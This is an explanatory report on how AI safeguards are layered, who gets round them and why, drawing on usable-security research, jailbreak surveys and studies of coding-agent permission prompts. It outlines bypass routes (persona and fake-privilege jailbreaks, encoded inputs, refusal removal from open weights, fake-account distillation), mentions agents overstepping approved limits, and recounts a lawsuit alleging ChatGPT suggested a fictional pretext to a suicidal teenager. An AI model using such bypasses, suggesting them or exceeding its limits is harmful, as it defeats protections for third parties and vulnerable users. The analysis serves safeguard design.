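# Who circumvents AI safeguards and what that implies for designing them

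## What are AI safeguards, and what counts as getting round one?

An AI safeguard is any measure meant to stop people from using an AI system for harm. This report is mainly about large language models, which are programs that answer requests in ordinary language and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. A model that helps a hospital's technicians secure their network could also help a criminal break into it. The companies that sell access to such models therefore train them to refuse some requests. They also add filters, account checks and rules on who may use which version. Circumvention means getting something from an AI system that a safeguard is meant to withhold, or switching the safeguard off.

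The leading companies combine several measures. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists access controls, safety training, classifiers (separate models that check inputs or outputs for forbidden content) and offline monitoring. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, similarly lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and the detection and disruption of threats after the event. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the security term "defense in depth" for this arrangement, in which each mechanism is imperfect, but together they make misuse very difficult.

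### One request and the layers it meets

Suppose someone with an ordinary account asks Claude Fable, the strongest Claude model available to the public, for an exploit, which is a program that uses a flaw in someone else's software to break into it.

Verified access is a layer of safeguards that applies before the person types anything. Approved users get a version of a model with fewer restrictions. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. To be approved under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as its rules stood in October 2026, applicants supply details for identity verification, describe their security work and attest to their own security controls. Anthropic then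 places them in one of three tiers. Independent researchers can apply only for the Defense tier, and Anthropic reviews every organisation applying for the Specialized tier together with the US government. Anthropic also monitors approved users for misuse and may narrow or withdraw their access.

The person in the example has no such grant, so the request goes to Fable, where classifiers check it. Anthropic has described a two-stage design that adds only about 1% to the computation required. A probe, which reads the model's internal activity rather than its words, screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that also read internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still producing it. People set the boundary between what a classifier blocks and what it allows. Anthropic's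 *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that, for biology, staff write a "constitution", a set of rules separating restricted from permitted content, then use it to build the classifier's training data.

If the classifiers miss the request, the model may still refuse it, because developers train the model to decline dangerous requests. The refusal comes from the same network that would otherwise write the exploit. OpenAI tests the model without the full set of production safeguards to see how well this training works on its own.

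The response a person sees depends on which layer caught the request. The model itself may decline. When a Fable classifier fires, the request goes to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* lists exploit generation and penetration testing (staged attacks on a system to find its weak points) among the tasks redirected to the company's Opus models. OpenAI lets users retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. These arrangements make sense only if the aim is to withhold the strong model's uplift, meaning how much better a person does a task with AI than with the other means available, rather than to bar the topic altogether.

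Redirection of this sort usually, but not always, comes with a notice. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, its restriction on work towards frontier language models weakened the answers without notifying the user. Fortune (2026) reported critics' objection that users should either get what they ask for or be told that they won't, and Anthropic then decided to make this safeguard visible too. A visible block can prompt a determined person to try something else. Hiding the block avoids this, but it also misleads honest users.

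The last layer works over days rather than seconds. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced a rule that the company would keep all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks that span many requests. The company has since exempted some business customers. OpenAI runs automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations, because it thinks someone trying to make a biological weapon would probably need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps. It therefore worries less about one answer slipping past one layer and relies on frequent refusals and bans to slow the attacker down. This reasoning is a hypothesis, as OpenAI acknowledges.

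Monitoring can also affect what a model refuses. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refuses more readily when the company has flagged a user as potentially high risk, so two people can enter the same prompt and get different answers.

### Three routes past the layers

Verbal bypass means getting round a safeguard with ordinary wording alone, such as a false pretext, role-play or persuasion. It is best suited to getting past trained refusals, because the model has little to go on except how the request reads. A good pretext can also get a request past a classifier, particularly in fields where harmful and legitimate work look alike. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom, and warns that sophisticated actors exploit this ambiguity to pass off dangerous tasks as ordinary research.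 Wording is less effective against monitoring, which also covers the account's other requests, or against identity checks that require evidence.

Technical bypass can defeat different safeguards, depending on the method. Encoded inputs and automated search, in which a program tries one variation after another, work against refusals and classifiers. Disguised accounts work against monitoring, suspension and access rules. Anthropic reports that distillation, which extracts a strong model's abilities by training another model on its answers, often uses thousands of fake accounts. Altering a model's weights, the numbers set during training, can remove its trained refusals. Anybody with the expertise can attempt this on an open-weight model, whose weights can be downloaded. Because the user runs the model without the maker's supervision, there is no company classifier or account check to back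 up the refusals.

Switching means leaving a guarded model for one with weaker safeguards or none. The guarded model's layers of safeguards all stay intact, but they no longer matter if the other model can do the job.

In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. It then ran the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, anyone who wanted only that output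 had no need to get past Fable's safeguards.

The line between verbal and technical methods is not always obvious. A user enters an encoded message in the same box as any other text, but it counts as technical because composing it takes more than ordinary wording: someone has to work out a transformation that gets through the checks and still makes sense to the model. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, repeat an earlier classification of jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model answer a request its safeguards should have stopped. It covers adopting a persona, shifting the model's attention to a second task such as translation, and claiming special privileges in the language of system administrators. All three are verbal, even the last, because the user is only pretending to have the privileges and no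 computer executes the command. Grosse and Ebert add that ordinary users may not rely on the heavy optimisation common in academic attacks.

Open-weight models raise a similar difficulty. Removing a model's refusals is a technical bypass, but downloading a copy from which someone else has already removed them is switching, which takes far less effort.

Some successful attempts to get past a safeguard should not count as circumvention. Companies set their classifiers to block some requests they believe are harmless, because this wider margin, which Anthropic calls the safety margin, lets fewer harmful requests through. It also causes false refusals, in which a safeguard blocks a legitimate request. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. When it redrew the boundary in August 2026, the number of biology requests going to the weaker model fell by about 85% in its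 tests. A nurse who reworded a question about lab results in July until Fable answered it would have got past the classifier, but would have obtained nothing that anybody wanted to withhold.

Anthropic would call the nurse's success a minor jailbreak, because it reaches only into the margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific harmful behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Grosse and Ebert use a broader, outcome-based definition that covers any attempt to overcome a system's built-in limitations. They asked survey respondents whether they had ever tried to make a chatbot produce something it had at first refused. By that wording, the nurse is a jailbreaker. Figures on how many people "jailbreak" will include some like her, so it matters which definition they are based on.

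### Whom a safeguard protects

The safeguards described so far protect other people, such as the owner of the software or the victims of a weapon. Some safeguards instead protect the user. For example, OpenAI further restricts sexual content and gore for ChatGPT users it believes are under 18. A sixteen-year-old who passes for an adult also gets round a safeguard, but bears most of the risk.

A single capable attacker who gets past a safeguard against biological weapons may be enough to cause a catastrophe, whereas an age limit that misses one teenager has still achieved nearly all of its purpose. An age limit also requires a good guess about who is typing, while a malware classifier can flag content regardless of who sent it. The same company may use trained refusals for both purposes, so a single count of "bypassed refusals" can combine bypasses by curious teenagers with attempts at serious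 crime.

Restrictions on distillation are harder to classify. Anthropic justifies them as protection for third parties, since a rival could release the copied abilities without safeguards. They also plainly protect Anthropic's business.

### Devising, copying and knowing the subject

Descriptions of circumvention as "skilled" often conflate three abilities: devising a new bypass, using one that somebody else devised, and having the subject knowledge to exploit the answer. Using an existing bypass may take no more than finding it and pasting it in. A person who can devise or use a bypass may still lack the subject knowledge, and so may extract a page of virology from a model without being able to tell whether it is right.

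This also means that we can't tell what kind of person got round a safeguard from the method they used. An encoded prompt is a technical bypass, but someone with no technical ability can copy one from a forum. Disguising a dangerous request as routine laboratory work requires only words, though a person may need years of training to choose them.

A draft scale from Anthropic for rating the severity of jailbreaks in cybersecurity scores these abilities separately. "Discoverability" measures how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score, while one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, can score zero. "Ease of weaponization" measures how much effort and skill with language models an attacker who already has the technique needs to turn it into a working attack. "Capability gain" concerns skill in cybersecurity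 itself. It is high if the output would speed up even an expert, and lower if the model mixes sound answers with bad ones, because the attacker still needs the judgement to tell them apart. "Breadth" measures how many different tasks the technique unlocks. The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

A jailbreak that adds no capability rates zero on the scale, however clever it is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability from 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. The scale is a draft and covers only cybersecurity, but the distinction between how clever a jailbreak is and how much capability it adds applies more widely.

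It also helps in interpreting the tests that companies publish, because safeguards can look stronger against some attackers than others. Before the release of Fable 5, one of Anthropic's outside partners sent the model harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Anthropic reports that the model complied with none of them. This is good evidence that the safeguards stop people who copy well-known techniques and give up after one message, but much weaker evidence that they stop people who devise their own and persist. An external bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws, ran for more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak, yet the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with expert testers, made progress towards one in a brief initial testing window. Three weeks later, Anthropic still knew of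 no universal jailbreak for the model.

A defence tested against one kind of person may do little to stop another. How well each of these layers works depends on who is trying to get past it, what they want, how skilled they are, and whether the people it blocks give up or find another way to do the same thing.

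## Why do people get round security controls?

People shared passwords, wrote them on sticky notes and clicked past warnings long before chatbots existed. Since the 1990s, researchers in usable security, the study of how protective measures work for their users, have investigated why. They have mostly studied employees, and the reasons they found had much more to do with getting work done than with mischief.

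*Security Circumvention* (Dey, Ghoshal and Lahiri, 2018) quotes a broad definition of circumvention by Blythe, Koppel and Smith, which covers users who fail to follow an intended procedure as well as those who actively defeat it. The definition includes a nurse who walks away from a computer without logging out and an executive who gives an assistant her password.

### Passwords and the compliance budget

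In *Users Are Not the Enemy*, Adams and Sasse (1999) doubted the view, common in security departments at the time, that careless users were to blame for weak passwords. They collected 139 responses to an online questionnaire, about half from employees of one technology company, and interviewed 30 people at that company and at a construction firm.

Many of these people had several passwords and had to change them often. One employee said he wrote his down because the company made him choose a new one every month. Others picked very simple words, or kept the same word and changed the number at the end, then mixed up the versions and had to write them down. The forced changes were meant to limit the damage from a stolen password, but they led people to choose passwords that were easier to steal. Half of the respondents said they wrote passwords down, and the other half left the question blank,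 so the true share could be anywhere from half to all.

People also objected to rules that didn't suit the way they worked. The technology company issued individual passwords to employees who worked in groups and wanted shared ones. Staff at the construction firm wanted individual passwords for personal information such as email, but had to use group passwords.

Some of the insecure behaviour came from ignorance. One employee thought a stranger would have little chance of guessing his wife's maiden name. Adams and Sasse put much of the blame for this on security departments, which told users as little as possible for fear of helping attackers. Most users took care when they saw a reason to. At the construction firm, where security was poor and the threats were obvious, users looked after their own passwords very well. One interviewee, however, used colleagues' passwords for certain transactions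 so that they would get the blame if anything went wrong.

Adams and Sasse also noticed that workarounds spread. Once people had got round one rule that seemed senseless, they thought less of the others. *The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) offered a more general account, based on interviews with 17 employees of two large companies. Employees weigh a rule's drawbacks and benefits for themselves, along with those they think it has for the organisation. They can put only so much effort into following rules, and the paper calls this limit their compliance budget. In this account, people comply up to a threshold, after which compliance declines.

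If this is right, nobody can judge a rule's burden by looking at that rule alone. An employee may accept a ten-second check in the morning but skip it in the afternoon, after forty others. Seventeen interviews are enough to suggest how this works, but not to measure anyone's budget.

### Herley's cost argument

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that users who reject security advice are often right to do so. Everyone who follows the advice pays for it in effort, but only the few who would otherwise have become victims benefit. Suppose an attack does harm *H* to each victim, and a piece of advice reduces a user's yearly chance of becoming a victim by Δ*p*. The advice is worth following only if

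yearly cost per user < Δ*p* × *H*.

One of Herley's examples is an attack that hits 1% of users each year and takes each victim ten hours to clear up. Averaged over all users, that is six minutes a year, or just under one second a day. A daily precaution that takes longer than this takes up more of users' time than the attack does, even if it works perfectly.

Herley's figures for phishing, in which criminals use fake websites to steal passwords, are more extreme. He estimated that it caught 0.37% of users a year. If each victim lost ten hours, the average loss was 2.22 minutes per user per year. Inspecting web addresses for a minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, about 164 times the expected loss. Herley also looked at the warnings that browsers display when they can't confirm a site's identity, and found no evidence that one had ever saved anybody from harm.

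Individual users often had even less to gain from being careful. Large American banks, for example, promised to refund money stolen from customers' accounts, so much of the benefit of a customer's caution went to the bank.

Herley objected only to treating users' time as free. He did not conclude that security advice is useless, and he accepted that strong passwords are better than weak ones. He also acknowledged that, for most attacks, nobody knew how many people became victims. This is a problem for his own argument too, because without those numbers it is as hard to show that a precaution fails the test as to show that it passes. The known rates also reflect the precautions some people already take, and they might rise if everyone stopped.

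People can also do what is rational without having reasoned about it. Someone who has judged a warning not worth reading and someone who no longer notices it will both click past it. Herley's calculation explains why ignoring warnings may do people little harm, but it doesn't show whether they decided to ignore them or stopped noticing them.

### Skilled and conscientious people

Security rules in hospitals can interrupt urgent work. Koppel, Smith and colleagues (2015), in *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations*, interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers and spoke to 19 security and IT staff. They found passwords taped to medical devices, and emergency supply rooms with the lock code written on the door. One physician's dictation system logged him out after five minutes, and logging in again took a minute. He estimated that he spent almost an hour and a half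 of a 14-hour day logging in.

People sometimes get round a control because the system leaves them no acceptable alternative. One records system would not let clinicians end a session until they had ordered blood thinners for any patient who met the criteria, even if the patient was already taking them. The clinicians ordered a second dose, logged out, then logged back in and cancelled the order. The second dose could have been lethal if a nurse had given it.

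The hospital staff who worked around security controls were trained professionals who cared about their patients and accepted that hospitals need security. Koppel and colleagues call workarounds the norm and report that staff often teach them as correct practice. The researchers did not try to count workarounds, so "the norm" is a judgement from observation rather than a measured rate.

In *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014) analysed interviews with 118 employees of a multinational company in the United States and Britain. All 118 understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. Yet 53 said that security mechanisms had blocked their main task, and 43 had resorted to unofficial practices in response. Thirteen described staff using other people's accounts because their own took so long to set up.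 One new team member got access only after about four months, when he was about to leave.

Kirlappos and colleagues use the term "shadow security" for the measures that security-conscious employees devise when they find the official ones unworkable. One employee, who had no encrypted memory stick, moved files on an ordinary one and then deleted the copy. He had clearly thought about the risk, but deleted files are often recoverable. Thirty-seven employees wrote down passwords they rarely used and took steps to protect the paper. Kirlappos and colleagues warn that such habits can give employees a false sense of security. Line managers often decided what was acceptable, but the three managers in the study had received no security training.

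Security expertise doesn't seem to make people much stricter about circumvention. Koppel, Blythe and colleagues (2016), in *Beliefs about Cybersecurity Rules and Passwords*, asked 15 security professionals and 13 general users when most staff would consider circumvention justified. Both groups most often chose a critical task, such as saving a life (79% of professionals and 83% of general users). More professionals than general users (57% against 42%) chose cases where the rules are so foolish that nothing else makes sense, but the samples are too small for the differences between the groups to mean much. The question was also about other people's views, so the answers don't show whether the respondents circumvent controls themselves.

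These studies are more informative about conscientious people than about circumventers as a whole. The 118 employees answered an invitation in a company newsletter, and the company's head of information security had encouraged them to take part. An employee stealing customer records would have been unlikely to volunteer. The interviews are good evidence that conscientious people often break security rules, but we can't use them to estimate what share of rule-breakers are conscientious.

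### The price of a permission prompt

AI agents offer a way to test these ideas on a new kind of control. A coding agent is an AI system that writes software, and it can run commands and change files on the user's computer as it works. Many agents ask for permission before doing this. The person who answers is the safeguard, and this safeguard fails if they approve requests without looking or turn the prompts off.

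To illustrate Herley's rule with invented numbers, suppose a developer gets 100 prompts a day, spends five seconds on each, and one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous. Checking them takes a little over eight minutes a day. A dangerous prompt turns up about once every 100 working days, after the developer has spent about 14 hours reading prompts.

If the developer always recognises the dangerous prompt, checking is worthwhile when the harm it prevents is worth more than 13.9 hours of the developer's time, or about $830 at $60 an hour. Preventing the loss of a company's customer database would easily justify the effort, but saving a scratch file would not.

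If the developer in the example recognises only some of the dangerous prompts, the threshold rises to 13.9 hours divided by the share recognised, which is 27.8 hours for somebody who misses half of them. The threshold also rises if the employer bears part of the loss. If the employer bears nine-tenths, the total loss must exceed 139 hours before checking is worthwhile for the developer, although it is worthwhile for the company at a much lower figure.

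The developer could also check selectively. Suppose all the dangerous prompts fell within a 1% that the developer could recognize at a glance, such as those that delete files. Reading only these would take 500 seconds per dangerous prompt instead of 50,000, plus the time spent glancing at the rest. A developer who approves most prompts without reading them might be careless, or might be saving attention for the ones that could be dangerous.

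### How developers answer the prompts

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. A perfect reviewer in the example above would approve 99.99%, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Users reject 39% of plans, which set out what Claude intends to do. They might dislike the approach rather than see a danger, but the figure still shows that the same people will stop and object when the question seems worth their attention.

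An Anthropic experiment gives better evidence of how much care people take. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. At that detection rate, the threshold in the example rises from 13.9 hours to about 102 hours.

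Testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At 5%, the threshold would be about 278 hours. The compliance budget explains this decline better than a fixed cost-benefit calculation does, because people run out of effort, while the fiftieth prompt takes no longer to read than the first and a dangerous command would do just as much damage. Testers may also have learned from dozens of harmless prompts that danger was rare, which would be a reasonable inference even though it led them to let dangerous commands through.

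The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing of their own to lose, so developers at work may be more careful. Anthropic also had a reason to publicise the result, because it was replacing most prompts with an automated classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic made the classifier the default for new sessions on several of its plans in August 2026.

Many users had already stopped answering prompts. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and that 62% of users had at some point either bypassed the checks or told the agent not to ask again about a type of shell command (a text instruction to the operating system).

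Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) puts the rate of full automatic approval at roughly 20% among new users, and it rises as they gain experience. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so those who turn off the prompts may still be supervising it. They seem to move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. Anthropic adds that manual approval is the default, so part of the change may be people adjusting the product to their preferences as they learn to use it.

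Independent researchers have found similar habits. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. An agent's action can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code, so careful code review doesn't make up for hasty approvals.

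Wu and colleagues also found that developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than developers who knew of none. This counts against the idea that ignorance is the main problem. It does not show that knowledge makes people careless, because those who use agents most may both hear about more incidents and grow more tired of prompts. The sample was not representative, as the researchers recruited through social media, referrals and a paid survey platform.

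For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that how much scrutiny people applied depended on the task's importance, the possible consequences, their trust in the agent and the time they had. The first two factors fit the idea of selective checking, but time pressure doesn't, because being in a hurry doesn't make a command less dangerous. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise against treating repeated approvals as a sign of what users want. They also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. In most cases where the agent overstepped its limits, a person had explicitly approved the action.

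Some prompts don't give even an attentive reader enough information to judge the risk. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents and files, links 80 of them to automatic approval and 31 to prompts that did not show users what they were approving. A prompt might display a routine-looking command to run a setup script, for example, but not the instructions inside the script. Spending a minute on that prompt instead of five seconds would make the user no safer, so in Herley's terms Δ*p* is close to zero.

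### Unapproved AI tools at work

Some employers approve certain AI tools and forbid others. Staff who use a forbidden tool are engaging in shadow IT, which Kirlappos and colleagues, quoting an earlier definition, describe as going around the IT department to get the services they want. These staff may not object to the AI tool's own safeguards. The employer's rule usually exists to protect its data, and staff who break it may only want a better or faster assistant than the approved one.

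The older interviews suggest why a ban of this kind would be hard to enforce. Of the 118 employees, 38 said they sometimes had to devise their own security solutions because IT support was slow or secure access took too long to set up. A chatbot makes this even easier, because it needs only a browser and an account. The interviews took place before these tools existed, so they give a reason to expect unapproved use but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

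A useful survey would have to separate employees who break a clear rule from those whose employer has never set one. It would also need to be anonymous and cover whether they had an approved tool that could do the job. Otherwise a high figure might mean that staff are defying their employers, or only that employers have been slow to set rules.

Getting round a ban can also create a new risk. Dey and colleagues give the example of an employee who uses an outside connection service to reach a blocked website. The employee still faces whatever danger the website posed, and also has to trust the service. Similarly, someone who pastes a confidential report into a personal chatbot account gives it to a company that may have no agreement with the employer.

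### When the user rejects the goal

A nurse who shares a password shares the hospital's goal of getting patients their treatment, so an easier login might win the nurse's cooperation. The same approach would not work with someone who asks an AI model for help with a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock up a victim's files and demand payment. An easier safeguard would only save the criminal time, because the criminal's goal is the harm that the safeguard is meant to prevent.

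Dey and colleagues' model helps to show which parts of the theory still apply to malicious users. In the model, a user gains *w* from circumvention and loses *p*, and so circumvents if *w* is greater than *p*. The loss *p* includes the expected punishment, the effort of learning the trick and the moral discomfort of harming one's own organisation. Malicious users have limited time, so making a bypass harder to learn raises *p* for them too. But they may feel no moral discomfort, and their gain may be large enough to justify weeks of work.

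Explaining security controls also affects employees and criminals differently. Dey and colleagues assume that the average employee would lose by circumventing a control, and that many who do it anyway have misjudged what they stand to gain and lose. Training makes their estimates more accurate, so fewer of them try. The man who thought his wife's maiden name was a good password fits this description fairly well. A criminal who wants working malware hasn't made that mistake, so training would not change his mind. Adams and Sasse urged security departments to tell users much more about threats and how controls work, while their opponents feared that this would help attackers. In an office, the benefit of informing users may well outweigh that risk, but anybody in the world can open an account with an AI company, so its explanations could also reach attackers.

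Permission prompts are closer to the office case than refusals are, because a developer who reads a prompt is often protecting their own files. A refusal to write malware protects a stranger, so the user gains nothing personally by accepting it. Whether a well-meaning user accepts a refusal depends on whether they agree with its purpose and think it applies to them. A toxicology student who gets a false refusal is in much the same position as the nurse, since she doesn't want anyone to be poisoned but still needs to finish her essay.

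Herley's rule can still justify safeguards that annoy many harmless users if the harm they prevent is large enough. A check that takes a million people one minute each uses about 16,700 hours, which is far too much to prevent ten hours of cleanup but worthwhile if it prevents one serious epidemic. His argument about average losses is strongest for frequent, modest harms. It is harder to apply to rare disasters because the result depends on a probability that nobody can measure well.

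Well-meaning and malicious circumvention can also occur in the same system. In the hospitals where clinicians routinely shared passwords, Koppel and colleagues also heard of a technician who had used a physician's PIN to create fake patient reports. Kirlappos and colleagues point out that widespread rule-breaking makes signs of an attack harder to detect. Similarly, if thousands of honest users reword requests that an AI company has wrongly blocked, the company's monitors could find it harder to spot the one user looking for a way to build a weapon.

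## How many people try to get past an AI's refusal, and why?

About a quarter of regular chatbot users in Britain have tried to get an answer that the chatbot at first refused to give. This estimate comes from Grosse and Ebert, who surveyed people in June and July 2024 through Prolific, an online panel that pays its members to take part in research. They screened a sample of 3,270 adults that closely matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity, and found that 1,166 used a chatbot at least once a week. Of these, 1,043 completed the main questionnaire. The researchers removed 137 who had rushed, failed a quality check or said they didn't use chatbots after all, which left 906.

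Asked whether a chatbot had ever intentionally refused them an answer or a task, 483 respondents said never, 186 said once and 165 said several times. Among those who had met a refusal, 107 said they had never tried to make the chatbot produce what it had refused, 114 said they had tried once and 117 said several times, for a total of 231 who had tried.

### One number, three percentages

Grosse and Ebert describe these 231 people as "a fourth" of their sample in one place and as 28% in another. The two figures use different denominators. The 231 are 25.5% of all 906 users, but 27.7% of the 834 who appear in the results for the question about refusals. Grosse and Ebert don't explain why the other 72 are missing from those results.

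Of the 351 people a chatbot had refused at least once, 231, or about two-thirds, had tried to get past a refusal. This share is a better guide to how people behave than the earlier percentages, because most people in the sample who hadn't tried had never been refused. If chatbots began refusing twice as many requests, the 28% would probably rise even if nobody's attitude changed.

Some of the refusals people reported may have been something else. When asked how they had noticed the refusal, 199 people said the chatbot had displayed its policy, which is fairly clear evidence, but 47 said it had produced an error. Another 159 said it kept failing to provide what they wanted, which could also happen if the chatbot had misunderstood the question.

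Weekly users made up 35.7% of the adults screened, so if the 906 were typical of them, about 9 or 10% of British adults had tried to get past a refusal by mid-2024. This estimate leaves out people who used chatbots less often. The survey also predates Claude Fable and GPT-6 Astra, and 93% of respondents used ChatGPT. Newer models may refuse different requests and be harder to persuade, and their users have had longer to learn what works. The two-thirds figure may have changed less than the 28%, because it depends less on how often a model refuses, but only repeating the survey could confirm that.

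### Fun, limits and information

Of the 231 people, 129 said they wanted to explore the chatbot's abilities and limits, 121 said they wanted entertainment, and 120 said they wanted the information. Each reason applied to slightly more than half of the group, since people could choose more than one and 103 did.

The questionnaire listed these reasons for respondents to choose from. Grosse and Ebert started with two and added testing limits after people who tried out a draft suggested it. Respondents could also write in their own reason, but none of the listed ones mentioned harm, and a toxicology student and a poisoner could both choose "to obtain desired information".

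Two people wrote in their own reasons. One was using the chatbot to help write a book and had trouble getting a gory scene. The other said that the chatbot had misinterpreted the request and that "I was doing nothing wrong". Both sound like the employees who shared passwords because they had work to finish, and many of those who wanted information may have been in the same position. The other two motives hardly appear in the older research on security at work, where people taped passwords to medical devices for practical reasons rather than for fun. Fewer false refusals would give people with a task to finish less to get around, but people who are testing limits will still look for refusals.

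Grosse and Ebert wonder whether "jailbreaking" is the right word for most of this behavior, and suggest that "exploring a new technology" may describe it better. That description fits the people who were playing or testing, but is less apt for those who still wanted what the AI had refused them.

### Who the 231 were

The group included 168 men (32% of the men in the sample) and 60 women (16% of the women). Age made no significant difference. The newest and the longest-standing users had tried more often than those in between, and so had people who rated themselves as more skilled with chatbots. People may also rate themselves as more skilled because they have talked a chatbot out of a refusal.

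Grosse and Ebert then put these and other traits into a regression, a statistical model that estimates how much each trait matters while holding the others constant. None of the traits predicted who would try to get past a refusal.

A clear difference between groups can disappear in a regression when traits overlap. Suppose that 40% of people who are confident with chatbots try to get past refusals, compared with 15% of everyone else, regardless of gender. If 70% of men but only 20% of women are confident, then about 33% of men and 20% of women will try, although gender itself has no effect. With real data, traits can overlap so much that a regression can't separate their effects, and neither is significant. In this survey, for example, people's ratings of their skill with technology and with chatbots were closely correlated.

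I would expect overlap between the traits to hide which one matters, but the traits together to still have predictive value. However, the regression as a whole was not significant either (p = 0.3, where the usual cut-off is 0.05).

One possible explanation is that the regression covered only people whom a chatbot had refused, since only they answered the question about trying to get past a refusal. Men might then stand out in the full sample because chatbots refuse them more often, even if they react to refusals the same way women do. Men of all ages were much more likely than women to use chatbots out of curiosity or for entertainment, which could lead to more refusals. Grosse and Ebert don't publish the regression's coefficients, so this explanation remains a guess.

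Even if the reported gender gap is accurate, it would do little to help a company identify these users, because a guess that a particular man had tried to get past a refusal would be wrong about two times in three.

### People who go looking for refusals

For some people, getting past a refusal is a hobby or a job. For *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 of them in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. They approached the most active participants in online discussions of how to make language models misbehave, then asked each one to suggest others.

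The interviewees included research scientists, software engineers, a penetration tester, an artist, a game designer and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Eight had doctorates, and two had not studied beyond high school. Nearly all were men, partly because the researchers approached twelve people who were not men and only four agreed to an interview.

Most of the interviewees attacked models in their spare time, for fun. One said, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Another described getting trapped for an hour or two in something he hadn't really meant to try. Failed attempts could be fun too. One interviewee who couldn't get a model to write a fight scene between two fictional characters asked instead for a story in which they discussed their feelings, and found it far more entertaining.

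Several people treated forbidden requests as a game in which the goal was to get the model to provide something specific, such as a drug recipe or ideas for crimes. One of them set these challenges for friends and family. The players wanted to win and had no use for the recipe. A company that sees only the request would struggle to tell a player from someone who intends to make the drug.

Many interviewees also worried about what the models might do. One wanted the public to see that these systems fail against a clever opponent, so that nobody would believe OpenAI's chief executive had them under control. Others hoped for attention or work. One interviewee's post about an amusing result reached about 100,000 people, and another said he wanted to be hired. Some already worked on red teams, which attack a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses.

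Inie and colleagues conclude that the activity is non-malicious, but this follows partly from how they defined and sampled it. They studied people who shared their results openly, which would exclude a fraudster who kept a working jailbreak private. They also acknowledge that interviewees would be unlikely to admit to anything illegal. The interviews covered a small community at its very beginning, when, by one participant's estimate, perhaps a dozen people were active on Twitter. The interviews are better evidence of the range of motives than of how common each one is.

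### Teenagers and people in crisis

Both studies leave out some of the people safeguards are supposed to protect. Grosse and Ebert surveyed only adults, and neither study covered people who turn to a chatbot while thinking about suicide. These people may very much want information that the chatbot refuses to give.

The best-documented case, that of Adam Raine, is still in dispute. Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August.

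Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed for the parents, alleges that OpenAI weakened the relevant safeguard before their son needed it. According to the complaint, ChatGPT at first refused outright to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, OpenAI instructed it to let users feel heard and not to leave the conversation. In February 2025, OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and instead asked the model to take extra care.

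The lawyers say that Adam then got past the remaining safeguards with a simple fictional pretext, and that ChatGPT had suggested it by offering to help if he was asking as a writer. They also say that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and had a record of his age, but nothing stopped the conversations.

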